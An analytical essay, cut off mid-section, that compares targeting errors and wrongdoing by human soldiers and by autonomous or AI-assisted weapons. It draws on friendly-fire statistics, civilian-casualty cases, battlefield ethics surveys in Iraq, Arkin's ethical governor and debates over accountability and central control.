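A hit rate is the share of drones that hit the target somebody chose. If that person chose the wrong target, better guidance makes the drone more likely to hit it.

Suppose operators pick the wrong target in 4% of launches, whichever drone they use. Piloted drones hit 15% of the time and guided drones 75% of the time.

| Invented figures | 1,000 piloted drones | 200 guided drones | 1,000 guided drones |
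|---|---|---|---|
| Right targets hit | 144 | 144 | 720 |
| Wrong targets hit | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Drones that miss | 850 | 50 | 250 |

The force needs 200 guided drones to destroy the same 144 targets, compared with 1,000 piloted ones. The guided drones hit just as many wrong targets, but far fewer come down in random places. If one miss in every hundred hurts a civilian, the piloted drones cause about 14 or 15 harmful events and the guided drones six or seven. If the force launches 1,000 guided drones instead, they cause about 32. So guidance could more than halve the harm to civilians or more than double it, depending on whether the army uses its better drones to save money or to attack more.

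The table assumes that operators choose equally well with both drones, which may not be true. Someone who has to select a vehicle from 500 metres away sees less of it than a pilot who can watch until the last second and steer away. If jamming then cuts the link, nobody can call off the attack.

The hit rate is even less informative for a drone that finds its own target. The drones near Bakhmut could have hit every target they selected, including people who should have been spared.

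### Civilians and piloted drones

These cases should be compared with the harm that remotely piloted drones do in the same war. A pilot's view of the target doesn't necessarily protect civilians. On 5 July, the day before the strike on Zaporizhzhia, RegioNews carried a report that Russian forces had deliberately flown a piloted drone into a car with civilians in it in the Donetsk region. If the report is accurate, the attack was wrongdoing, and the pilot aimed using a camera picture, which the Zaporizhzhia drone's operators lacked.

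Other deaths are hard to attribute to anyone's choice of target. *Russia blasts Zaporizhzhia with glide bombs while Ukrainian drones kill 9* (Novikov, 2026) reports that debris from Ukrainian drones killed six people in a small Russian town on the Black Sea. Debris can fall on a house after an interception however well the drone's target was chosen, so a total of civilians killed by drones would mix such deaths with those from bad targeting and deliberate attacks.

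Comparing total deaths would also make autonomous drones look far safer than they may be, because piloted drones fly so many more missions. Ukrainian drone operators filed over 3 million reports on missions to attack enemy targets between March and the start of October 2026, according to UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026). A fair comparison needs mission counts like this, but the published totals don't show how many of those missions hit civilians or Ukrainian troops.

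### One strike and an unknown number of flights

Ukraine says the Russian trials began in May and that the drones came in waves, but it hasn't given a total, so we can't estimate how often these drones kill civilians. Even if we knew that Russia had flown exactly 100 drones like the one that hit the apartment building, and that only this one had killed civilians, the estimate would be very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18.

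The cases that become public are also unlikely to be typical. The Zaporizhzhia strike attracted attention because it killed people in a city that Ukraine controls, where investigators could collect wreckage and happened to find readable computers. If a searching drone kills a family behind Russian lines, Ukrainian investigators may have nothing to examine, and missing such cases makes autonomous drones look safer than they are. Harmless crashes in fields may also go unreported, which has the opposite effect.

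If the investigators are right about Zaporizhzhia, that one well-documented case is enough to refute the claims that autonomous drones are too primitive for armies to use near civilians and that armies will wait until the drones can fly around a building. It doesn't show whether a piloted drone would have been safer on the same mission. Ukraine could start to answer that question for its own drones if every mission report recorded how the drone was guided and what it hit. Drones like those near Bakhmut send back no video, so somebody would have to visit the site to see what they hit.

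## How often human forces hit the wrong target

Records of human mistakes in war are mostly counts of victims, not attacks. We can use them to work out what share of an army's deaths came from friendly fire, and sometimes why soldiers shot civilians, but usually not how many mistakes soldiers make per thousand attacks.

### Friendly fire as a share of deaths

A 1982 US Army study of 269 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam put friendly fire at less than 2% of battle casualties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire*. Military writers often repeated the figure. *Friendly Fire* (1992), by the Army medical officer Sa'adah, called such numbers "nonsense" and cited casualty surveys that had found rates five or possibly ten times as high. Surveys can include cases that nobody reported as friendly fire, because they start with the casualties and try to establish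 what hit them. *Who Goes There* (1993), a US Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, also rejected the 2% figure. It found shares of 12% or more wherever good data existed, and suggested that 15–20% might be normal.

The friendly-fire count for the 1991 Gulf War also rose after further investigation. The Pentagon first reported six incidents and 11 American deaths. Investigators then tested for chemical traces of American munitions and raised the totals to 28 incidents, 35 deaths and 72 injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*.

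Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), two British defence analysts, list deaths in the 2003 invasion of Iraq by cause. The table combines their figures with those for 1991.

| War and force | Friendly-fire casualties | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War 1991, US | 35 deaths | 148 combat deaths | 24% |
| Gulf War 1991, US | 107 killed or injured | 615 killed or wounded | 17% |
| Iraq 2003, US | 19 deaths | 109 combat deaths | 17% |
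| Iraq 2003, US | 19 deaths | 139 deaths from all causes | 14% |
| Iraq 2003, UK | 6 deaths | 14 combat deaths | 43% |
| Iraq 2003, UK | 6 deaths | 33 deaths from all causes | 18% |

The British share more than doubles if we exclude accidents and other non-combat deaths, although the number of mistakes is the same. Early counts can also mislead. A preliminary analysis put the American share in 2003 at about 11% of 115 battle deaths, which Air & Space Forces Magazine took as a sign of notable progress since 1991. The later figure of 17% makes that progress look much smaller.

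These shares depend on how many soldiers the enemy kills as well as on how many die by friendly fire, so they aren't error rates. In 1991, enemy action killed 113 of the 148 Americans who died in combat. If the Iraqis had killed ten times as many, the friendly-fire share would have been 3% instead of 24%, and American forces would have looked eight times safer despite making the same number of mistakes. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that American weapons dominated the battlefield so completely that almost anything that hit a soldier was likely to be American.

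An army could reduce its total deaths by accepting some friendly fire. The Office of Technology Assessment warns that very strict rules about when to shoot might save some soldiers from their own side but let the enemy kill more. The friendly-fire share also leaves out civilians.

### How soldiers come to shoot their own side

Misidentification causes only some friendly fire. Of 58 earlier incidents in which American troops fired directly at their own side, the US Army attributed 45% to poor coordination, 26% to misidentifying the target and 19% to inexperience. The causes of the rest were unknown.

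Poor coordination led to one of the worst cases of 2003, which *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018) describes. CNA, the Center for Naval Analyses, is a research organisation that works for the US military. In a battle at Nasiriyah on 23 March, a company of Marines under heavy fire called for air support, not knowing that another company had crossed a bridge ahead of it. The pilots of the A-10 attack aircraft heard that there were no friendly forces beyond the bridge, and made at least eight attacks there. When the company across the bridge tried to retreat, the company that had called for support told the pilots not to let the vehicles back across. Nobody realised what was happening for about 20 minutes. At least 10 Marines died from American fire, which seems to be more than half of the American friendly-fire deaths in the whole invasion. As on the *Gettysburg*, the attacks continued because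 the people in charge of them shared a false belief about where their own side was.

Better equipment might have prevented some other cases. Two days later, near Basra, the commander of a British Challenger 2 tank saw what he took for enemy soldiers and got permission to fire. The first shell injured several men from another British tank unit. A few minutes later, he mistook one of their tanks for an enemy vehicle, and his second shell killed two soldiers. Investigators found that his map, gun indicator and laser rangefinder were all misaligned or inaccurate. With accurate readings, he could have seen that the target was on the friendly side of a canal.

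Checking doesn't help if all the information is wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted enemy radio messages indicated that fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to shoot, and they fired at the wrong place. A panicked radio call alerted him to the mistake. A bullet had hit one Ranger, and a ricochet had nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision.

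Ramos concludes that armies should not let machines make such decisions in close combat, because machines calculate but can't judge. His own case barely supports this, since human judgement failed. It doesn't support the opposite conclusion either, because an autonomous weapon with the same reports would probably have fired too. Ramos thinks software that combined sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have helped, but there would have had to be a contradiction in the evidence for it to find.

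### Civilians mistaken for fighters

According to CNA, about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan happened because someone mistook civilians for fighters, not because the civilians were too close to a real target.

Soldiers made many of these mistakes when they thought they were about to be attacked. In May 2011, soldiers at an outpost in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on a ridge near a spot from which fighters had attacked them before. Insurgents had attacked the outpost every day that week. None of the people wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to be carrying a slung weapon. The people were girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The attack on them killed one girl and wounded four.

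This is some of the best evidence in favour of autonomous weapons. A machine has no fear of dying, and an army can accept losing one, so it could hold fire until it had identified the target with more certainty. But the army would have to program it to wait, and the machine would also have to be able to tell a sickle from a weapon.

People can mistake civilians for a threat even when they are far from danger themselves. In February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours, believing that they carried fighters on their way to attack American troops. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the troops. Analysts watching the same video told the crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground, who had to decide whether to attack, didn't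 know this. Helicopters fired on the convoy and stopped when their pilots saw people whose brightly coloured clothes suggested that they were women. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

Errors arose well before anyone fired. CNA lists cases in which forces linked intelligence to the wrong person, misread someone's appearance or behaviour, or lost track of what was happening around them. A final human check sometimes limited the damage, as in Uruzgan, but it couldn't make up for information lost earlier.

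CNA is also sceptical of comparing autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier. At a United Nations meeting in 2017, someone worried that an autonomous weapon wouldn't notice that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. CNA replies that American soldiers in Afghanistan had killed several people who seemed threatening and later turned out to be mentally ill or impaired.

### What changed in 2009

In May 2009, an American attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by the US military's own estimate. General Stanley McChrystal, who soon took command of the international force, made protecting civilians a priority. Planners placed snipers in advance so troops would need artillery or bombs less often. Surveillance teams studied what was normal in an area before judging anything suspicious. Troops trained on real cases and learned to wait when they could. Many of these measures let forces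 make difficult decisions before any shooting began.

*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a study by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a division of the US Joint Staff, found that the force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, and fewer per incident in air strikes. The available data showed no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in friendly casualties.

This is encouraging, but reliable counts of civilian casualties began only in 2009, so nobody can make a precise comparison with earlier years. The study also omits the numbers behind its conclusion, and the Joint Staff was partly judging its own work. Larry Lewis wrote both the study and the CNA reports, so those reports don't independently confirm its findings.

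Still, it suggests that common standards, which Bogosian counts in favour of autonomous weapons, can also make soldiers less accident-prone. An autonomous weapon that was safer than soldiers in 2008 might no longer have been safer by 2011.

The content of the standards also mattered. The force in Afghanistan had adopted rules to protect civilians in 2005, 2007 and 2008, but they did not stop the worst incidents. The Joint Staff study found that orders worked better when they addressed the actual causes of casualties, and that some orders accidentally removed non-lethal options. The improvement did not require top commanders to make every decision. CNA describes an approach in which brigades or battalions kept control, with resources and authority from above.

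People can also fail to pass on what they have learned. From 2005, American forces in Iraq found ways to reduce shootings at checkpoints, but troops in Afghanistan didn't seem to benefit from them. Lessons about air strikes in Afghanistan didn't reach the NATO forces that bombed Libya in 2011. From the start of its campaign against the Islamic State, the United States did apply what it had learned, so such failures aren't inevitable, but each new force has to learn the rules again.

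### Drones and crewed aircraft

Lewis also compared air strikes by drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan, using military data from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Drone strikes were about ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties, according to Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes*. When a strike harmed civilians, the number of casualties was about the same for both types of aircraft, according to a passage from Lewis quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*.

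This surprised people who thought drones were unusually precise. Lewis blamed the way forces used drones. The chain of command was complicated, information didn't reach the people who needed it, and the drones' reputation for precision encouraged careless procedures.

As Duck of Minerva (2016), a political science blog, points out, drones have pilots too, so his result isn't evidence against autonomous weapons.

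The two kinds of aircraft may also have flown different missions, an objection that appears on Duck of Minerva as well. Different missions alone could explain a tenfold gap only if the most dangerous type of mission was at least ten times as risky for civilians as the safest. That is possible, since attacking a house in a village can endanger far more civilians than attacking a lone gunman on a hillside.

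Outsiders can't check the finding. All but the study's executive summary was classified when Geographical Imaginations' *drones and civilian casualties in afghanistan* (2013) discussed it. Without the number of strikes and incidents of each type, we can't compare similar missions or tell how much of the gap might be chance. CNA itself limits the finding to that period and context. The finding is good evidence that a weapon with excellent sensors can do badly in practice, but poor evidence about how dangerous drones are in general.

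### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as one. By about 2017, walls separated the school from the rest of the compound, and later satellite images showed a football pitch and brightly painted buildings. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database, according to *Minab School Strike*, The Free Press Journal's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

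American planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. It also proposed and ranked targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, but people made the final decisions, and there is no evidence that software decided on its own to attack the school. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that try to prevent civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

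Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. Much of the other information comes from anonymous officials. By mid-October, the Pentagon had not released its report, and officials planned to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

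A tally of mistakes by weapon type would list the school strike under human-operated weapons, because people approved the target. But the strike is a misleading example of what people do without machines, since software helped choose the targets and set the pace. It is also not an example of an autonomous weapon's mistake. The crucial error was made in a database years before the war, and it might have led planners to the school even without Maven.

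We would need to know whether people working more slowly would have caught the mistake. They would have had more time to look at recent images, but they might have trusted the database too. A missile able to recognise a playground might have turned away, so more autonomy at the end of the flight could conceivably have saved the children. A useful record of such strikes would include what the software proposed, how long people had to check each proposal and how often they rejected one.

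In both Minab and Uruzgan, someone had noticed evidence that civilians were there, but it didn't reach the people who decided to attack. Software could be very good at passing on such information if it is connected to the right database.

### Were the dangers overstated?

Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, considered common fears about military AI, including that autonomous weapons couldn't tell civilians from fighters and that nobody would be accountable for what they did. He judged the real risk to be "low", arguing that armies would approve each weapon only for settings where it could distinguish its targets, and that planning, rules of engagement and the chain of command would limit what it could do.

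He did not think military AI was safe in general. He warned that operators might trust it too much, that poor data could undermine it, and that it could make the reasons for attacking a target harder to understand. The reported failures at Minab fit the first two warnings well, as staff reportedly trusted Maven to find errors in data that was out of date.

However, his reassurance depended on the institutions around the weapon, and those can get worse. The measures Lewis praised in Afghanistan needed staff and time, and planners at Minab had less of both. The Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, if investigators are right about it, is a more direct problem for his argument, because he expected armies to keep weapons out of places where they don't work well.

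His argument against requiring perfection was stronger. Drawing on work by the philosophers Simpson and Müller, he proposed that an autonomous weapon should pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would, and that armies should use performance data to compare the two. The American military had enough data from Afghanistan to compare drones with crewed aircraft, but it classified the details.

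## Deliberate wrongdoing: soldiers, machines and those who command them

The soldiers who fired on the girls cutting grass in Kunar thought they were shooting at fighters. Soldiers also harm civilians on purpose, and better information doesn't prevent that. Some supporters of autonomous weapons think machines would behave better, because a machine can't get angry or want revenge. But wrongdoing can also start with an order, and then it matters whether the people who receive it can refuse.

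### What soldiers admitted in Iraq

Official records probably miss a lot of abuse, because people who know about it often have reasons to keep quiet. One alternative is to survey soldiers anonymously, as an Army team of mental health specialists did in Iraq between late August and early October 2006. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Commanders in Iraq had asked it to include questions about ethics for the first time, according to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*.

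*Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reports that about 10% of the troops said they had mistreated civilians by stealing from them, needlessly damaging their property, or hitting or kicking them. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. The roboticist Ronald Arkin lists more of the findings in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, including that 17% of the troops thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and that angry troops were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians.

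About a tenth of the troops said that they had mistreated civilians, and more than a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, then said that anger was normal in people who had seen their friends killed, and praised the troops' leaders "because they're not acting on those thoughts". This contradicts what the troops said about mistreating civilians, though she may have been thinking of torture.

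Published accounts of the survey disagree about some numbers. Arkin's list implies that 55% of soldiers would have reported a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts the figure at 44%. It also reports that 13% of soldiers had needlessly damaged property, which is hard to reconcile with an official total of about 10% for all kinds of mistreatment. It seems best not to rely on the exact percentages, but on either account about half of the soldiers were unwilling to say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing a civilian.

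The true rate of mistreatment could well be higher, since some soldiers may not have trusted the promise of anonymity. The questions were also about harm "when it was not necessary", so a soldier who thought he had a good reason to kick someone could honestly answer no. The survey counted soldiers who had done something at least once, not how often they did it. The questions about soldiers' own violence covered only hitting and kicking, so the survey doesn't measure how often soldiers murder civilians.

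### Training with film clips

After the results came out in May 2007, General David Petraeus, who commanded coalition forces in Iraq, wrote to his troops about their values, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*. His letter seems to have had little effect, since a second survey in mid-2007 found about as much mistreatment as the first.

One of the generals under him then ordered ethics training for his whole division, which Warner and colleagues evaluated in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The training took 60 to 90 minutes. Officers taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, and so on down to small groups of soldiers who fought together. Participants watched clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed what they would do. The researchers compared 397 soldiers who answered the 2007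 survey with 421 from the same brigade who answered three to four months after the training.

| Soldiers who said they… | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed civilians | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| had needlessly damaged property | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| had needlessly hit or kicked a civilian | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| had seen a comrade mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing a civilian | 41.6% | 64.4% |

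These are large improvements for such a short lesson. The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, since it is based on 24 soldiers before the lesson and 14 after, but the other changes are probably too large for that.

It is harder to be sure that the training caused the improvement. The researchers had no untrained brigade for comparison, and the training had taught soldiers which answers their leaders wanted to hear. The later months may also have been quieter. The first group had been in Iraq for three to four months, and 50% had come under attack or ambush during the deployment. The second group had been there for most of a year, but only 51% had. Soldiers who had seen more combat were more likely to mistreat civilians, so a lull in the fighting could explain some of the improvement. But the researchers point out that soldiers elsewhere in Iraq tended to behave worse the longer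 they stayed.

Combat exposure may explain some of the abuse that is popularly blamed on soldiers' mental health problems. In 2006, soldiers who screened positive for such problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a civilian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. But Warner and colleagues also found that post-traumatic stress no longer predicted mistreatment once they accounted for how much combat a soldier had seen. Only 28 of their soldiers admitted to damaging property or to hitting or kicking someone, so this finding is tentative. If it is right, armies can't prevent abuse just by screening out troubled soldiers, because heavy fighting makes ordinary soldiers behave worse too.

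### Arkin's case for machines

Arkin is convinced that autonomous weapons can eventually behave better than soldiers, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. A machine can hold its fire because it has no life of its own to protect, though an army that has paid millions for it may program it to shoot first. Designers can also build it without anger or frustration. He also thinks a machine could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already believe, as the crew of the *Vincennes* may have done when they mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter.

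Arkin also lists other writers' explanations for war crimes. Machines would remove some of these causes, such as revenge for dead friends, immaturity and pleasure in killing, but not others, such as unclear orders or pressure from above for a high body count. He then lists reasons people kill civilians, including ethnic cleansing, collective punishment and strategic advantage, and says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That may be true, but the people who give the orders often have these reasons, and a machine could carry out a massacre without having such reasons itself.

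He also suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could record and report abuses, which might deter soldiers from committing them. This could be useful in an army where so many soldiers wouldn't report a comrade. But it doesn't require an autonomous weapon, since an unarmed robot with a camera could do the same.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech designed software, called an ethical governor, to keep an armed robot within the law. It is named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapon, and checks every attack before the robot can carry it out.

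The process starts when the control software proposes an attack. The robot's perception software has already labelled the target, for example as a combatant, and estimated how certain that label is. If that estimate is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot can't fire, though it can try to get a better look.

The governor then retrieves its constraints. Some encode the rules of engagement for the particular mission. Others encode the laws of war and stay the same from one mission to the next. Changing these takes "two-key" permission, so nobody can do it alone. The governor checks the prohibitions first, such as a ban on attacking targets close to a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack. Even if none applies, it blocks the attack unless the rules of engagement require the robot to fire.

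The last step is to estimate the harm. Starting with the most effective weapon, the governor compares the positions from which the robot could destroy the target without breaking a prohibition, and selects the one from which firing would do the least damage to the surroundings. If that damage is too great for the target's military importance, the governor moves on to a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the robot doesn't fire. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports to the operator which constraint was responsible.

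The robot can therefore fire only if

*T* and not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or …) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or …) and *D*,

where *T* means that the target's label is certain enough, each *F* is a prohibition that applies, each *O* is an obligation to fire that applies, and *D* means that the expected damage is acceptable.

Everything after *T* depends on *T* being right. Suppose a village has 2,000 inhabitants, of whom 100 are fighters. The perception software recognises 90% of the fighters but also misidentifies 5% of the civilians as fighters. It will then label 90 fighters and 95 civilians as fighters, so more than half of the people it marks as targets are civilians. If the software assigns high confidence to those labels, the governor will check whether each of the 95 is standing near a cultural landmark, but it won't detect that they are civilians. The software could correct for the small proportion of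 fighters in the village, but somebody would have to know that proportion.

Arkin's team tested its prototype in a robot simulator. A simulation can show that the governor applies its rules correctly to the evidence it receives, but not that a camera in a real village would supply the right evidence. The team said it was assuming that accurate target recognition would eventually be possible. Arkin lists such recognition among the "daunting problems remaining", along with turning the law into rules a computer can use. The law doesn't set how many civilian deaths are too many for a given target, so somebody has to put numbers on the deaths and the target's value. Language models may handle vague rules better, and researchers have begun to test them on the law of war.

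An army could fit a governor to a human-operated weapon, just as it could fit a device that blocks fire at friendly aircraft. The governor would block some of the unlawful attacks an angry soldier tried to make, and the soldier might notice mistakes in perception that the governor can't.

### Judgement and compassion

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) mainly objects that autonomous weapons lack human judgement and compassion. It argues that they would miss subtle cues such as tone of voice or facial expression, couldn't properly weigh harm to civilians against military gain, and couldn't calm someone down to avoid using force.

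Many of these points are about policing, where officers may kill only as a last resort. Soldiers don't have to reason with the crew of an enemy tank before attacking it. The objection is therefore strongest for weapons that search for fighters among civilians, and weak for those that attack missiles or warships.

Human Rights Watch also thinks it unlikely that a machine could ever interpret people's behaviour as accurately as people do. Better software could prove this prediction wrong, but the organisation's objection about dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine can't understand the value of the life it takes and reduces its victims to data points. Someone could accept this argument and still believe that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians.

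Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees clearly, thinks rationally and keeps his temper, whereas real soldiers suffer from biases, exhaustion and rage. He argues that compassion isn't necessary for obeying international humanitarian law, that it sometimes leads to bad results, and that anger and stress do far more harm than compassion does good.

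The surveys from Iraq support part of this, since angry soldiers were more likely to mistreat civilians. But they also show some evidence of restraint. Among the 397 soldiers whom Warner and colleagues studied before the training, 34 had seen a comrade mistreat a civilian, and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from doing so. Some of the 20 may have exaggerated, but a count of abuses still leaves out those that soldiers prevent, as well as the times soldiers take pity on an enemy they could lawfully have shot.

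Heller concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obey the law better than soldiers. His point about idealised soldiers is good, but a similar objection applies to his own comparison of real soldiers with machines that don't exist yet. The training study suggests that real soldiers can also improve.

### Who is to blame?

If an autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully, it may be hard to find anyone to punish. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame the engineers, the commander or the machine. He concluded that international law should prohibit such weapons, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for wrongful killing. Human Rights Watch says that courts would struggle to convict operators for the unpredictable actions of a machine they can't understand, and that programmers would be difficult to sue.

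Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, replies that commanders already share responsibility for what others do under their orders. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green and other soldiers left their post and raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi. Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The Army had waived its usual standards to enlist him despite his criminal record. Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and on a combat stress screening form he had listed killing Iraqis as his only interest. Green was guilty of murder, but Schieman thinks his leaders were also to blame for keeping an obviously dangerous man in the field.

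By the same reasoning, a commander is to blame for the civilians a weapon kills if she sent it out when she knew, or should have known, that it couldn't tell civilians from fighters. This reasoning works well when there were warning signs, but less well if the weapon had passed demanding tests and then failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. But soldiers make honest mistakes too, and often nobody is punished for those either.

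Bogosian adds that an army could discipline many people for a machine's mistakes, including the commander, the maintenance crew, the buyers and the manufacturer. With so many people to hold responsible, each may find it easier to blame the others. Schieman concludes, more gloomily, that many more people could come to share the blame for wrongful killings.

Human accountability often fails, especially when soldiers won't report each other. A machine that recorded every order and every attack could leave much better evidence of who did what. Investigators would still need access to the recordings, which the people who gave the orders might control.

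### Orders that soldiers refuse

An autonomous weapon wouldn't have done what Green did, because it has no desires. But it might carry out an order that most soldiers would refuse.

Bogosian thinks people should worry less about accidents and more about who would control autonomous weapons in a domestic struggle for power. He points out that soldiers who broke with their governments helped the revolutions in Sudan and Armenia that began in 2018, and that the police and army made President Evo Morales of Bolivia step down in 2019. A ruler who wants to shoot protesters normally needs the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom might refuse, desert or warn the victims. With enough autonomous weapons, he might need only a few operators and technicians.

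But soldiers who can abandon a dictator can also overthrow an elected government, and Bolivians still disagree about which happened in 2019. Bogosian doubts that making rebellion harder is always bad, since many rebellions leave a country worse off. He also suggests that automation could weaken a regime's hold on power, because an army can send a gun crew, but not an automatic air-defence gun, to guard the presidential palace against a crowd.

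He expects autonomous weapons to make governments slightly less likely to murder civilians on a large scale. In his view, the people who carried out the worst state killings of the 20th century rarely objected, so using machines instead would have changed little, except that machines wouldn't have committed the rapes and other cruelties those people added. He thinks smaller massacres more often come from soldiers or police acting on their prejudices, sometimes against the government's wishes, and that centrally controlled machines could prevent those.

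This probably understates how much refusal matters. Historians can study massacres that soldiers carried out, but a massacre that soldiers refused to commit may leave little trace. A ruler who expects his troops to refuse may never give the order.

### When central control reduces wrongdoing

Suppose soldiers commit *r* abuses a year on their own initiative, leaders give *u* unlawful orders, and soldiers refuse a share *q* of those orders. If each order that soldiers carry out counts as one abuse, the total is

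*r* + *u*(1 − *q*).

Machines that obey every order and do nothing on their own initiative would commit *u* abuses. They would therefore commit fewer abuses than soldiers if *r* is greater than *uq*, that is, if soldiers commit more abuses on their own initiative than they prevent by refusing orders.

| Invented figures for one year | Law-abiding leaders | Abusive leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Abuses on soldiers' own initiative | 40 | 40 |
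| Unlawful orders | 2 | 200 |
| Unlawful orders that soldiers refuse | 1 | 100 |
| Total abuses by soldiers | 41 | 140 |
| Total abuses by machines | 2 | 200 |

Replacing the soldiers with machines prevents almost all of the abuse under law-abiding leaders, but increases it by more than 40% under abusive ones. The increase depends on how often soldiers refuse unlawful orders. If the soldiers under abusive leaders refused only 5% of them, they would commit 230 abuses, and replacing them with machines would reduce abuse even there. This is roughly Bogosian's view of the worst state killings.

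The model probably underestimates the danger from machines. Leaders who know that their weapons will obey may give more unlawful orders. One order from a leader can also kill far more people than one angry soldier, so counting each as a single abuse leaves out much of the danger.

Abuse can also start in the middle of the chain of command, such as when a local commander orders his men to burn a village. Headquarters can stop him if it controls what the weapons can attack. Central control can therefore prevent abuse by anyone below the people who hold it, but it gives those people more power to commit abuses themselves. It would give the same power to any outsiders who managed to seize it.

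Better discipline for soldiers doesn't involve the same trade-off. The training in Iraq spread a common standard throughout a division, but also taught soldiers to recognise and report wrongdoing, which could make them more likely to refuse an unlawful order. Central standards can therefore reduce abuse in the ranks without giving leaders an army that can't refuse orders.

### A ban on attacking a country's own people

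Bogosian proposes a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people, even if ordered to. He thinks this is politically feasible, at least in the United States, where even police use of facial recognition is very controversial.

The rule would be hard to put into software. Citizenship isn't visible on camera, and a government that persecutes a minority may declare that its members aren't citizens. A simpler version would stop the weapons from working inside the country's borders, but a country under invasion, such as Ukraine, needs weapons that work there.

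A weapon programmed to reject unlawful orders might also reject lawful ones, perhaps because its software misidentifies enemy soldiers as civilians, so armies will want a way to override it. The American directive requires that many autonomous weapons can be reprogrammed quickly, but this ability would also let someone remove a ban on shooting protesters.

Arkin's two-key rule stops one person from changing the constraints alone, but it offers little protection if both people answer to the same president. A court or a legislature would have to hold one key, and keep it after a change of government, because weapons bought by a law-abiding government can still be in service when an abusive one takes over.

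## Experiments and trials

The main reason to have a person approve each attack is that the person can reject it when the machine is wrong. Accident investigators mostly see cases in which that safeguard failed. In an experiment, researchers can choose when the machine makes a mistake and count how often people notice. They can also put AI models in charge of simulated wars, or test real machines outside combat.

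### Advice from a random robot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to decide whether to fire missiles from a simulated drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had had. After a robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and then they chose whether to fire. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

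The robot said that it could be wrong, but participants didn't know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 participants from a university, and 67% of the time in the second, which had 423 online participants. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer.

| Targets identified correctly | First experiment | Second experiment |
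|---|---|---|
| Person before advice | 72% | 65% |
| Person after advice (calculated here) | 63% | 53% |
| Robot alone (calculated here) | 50% | 50% |

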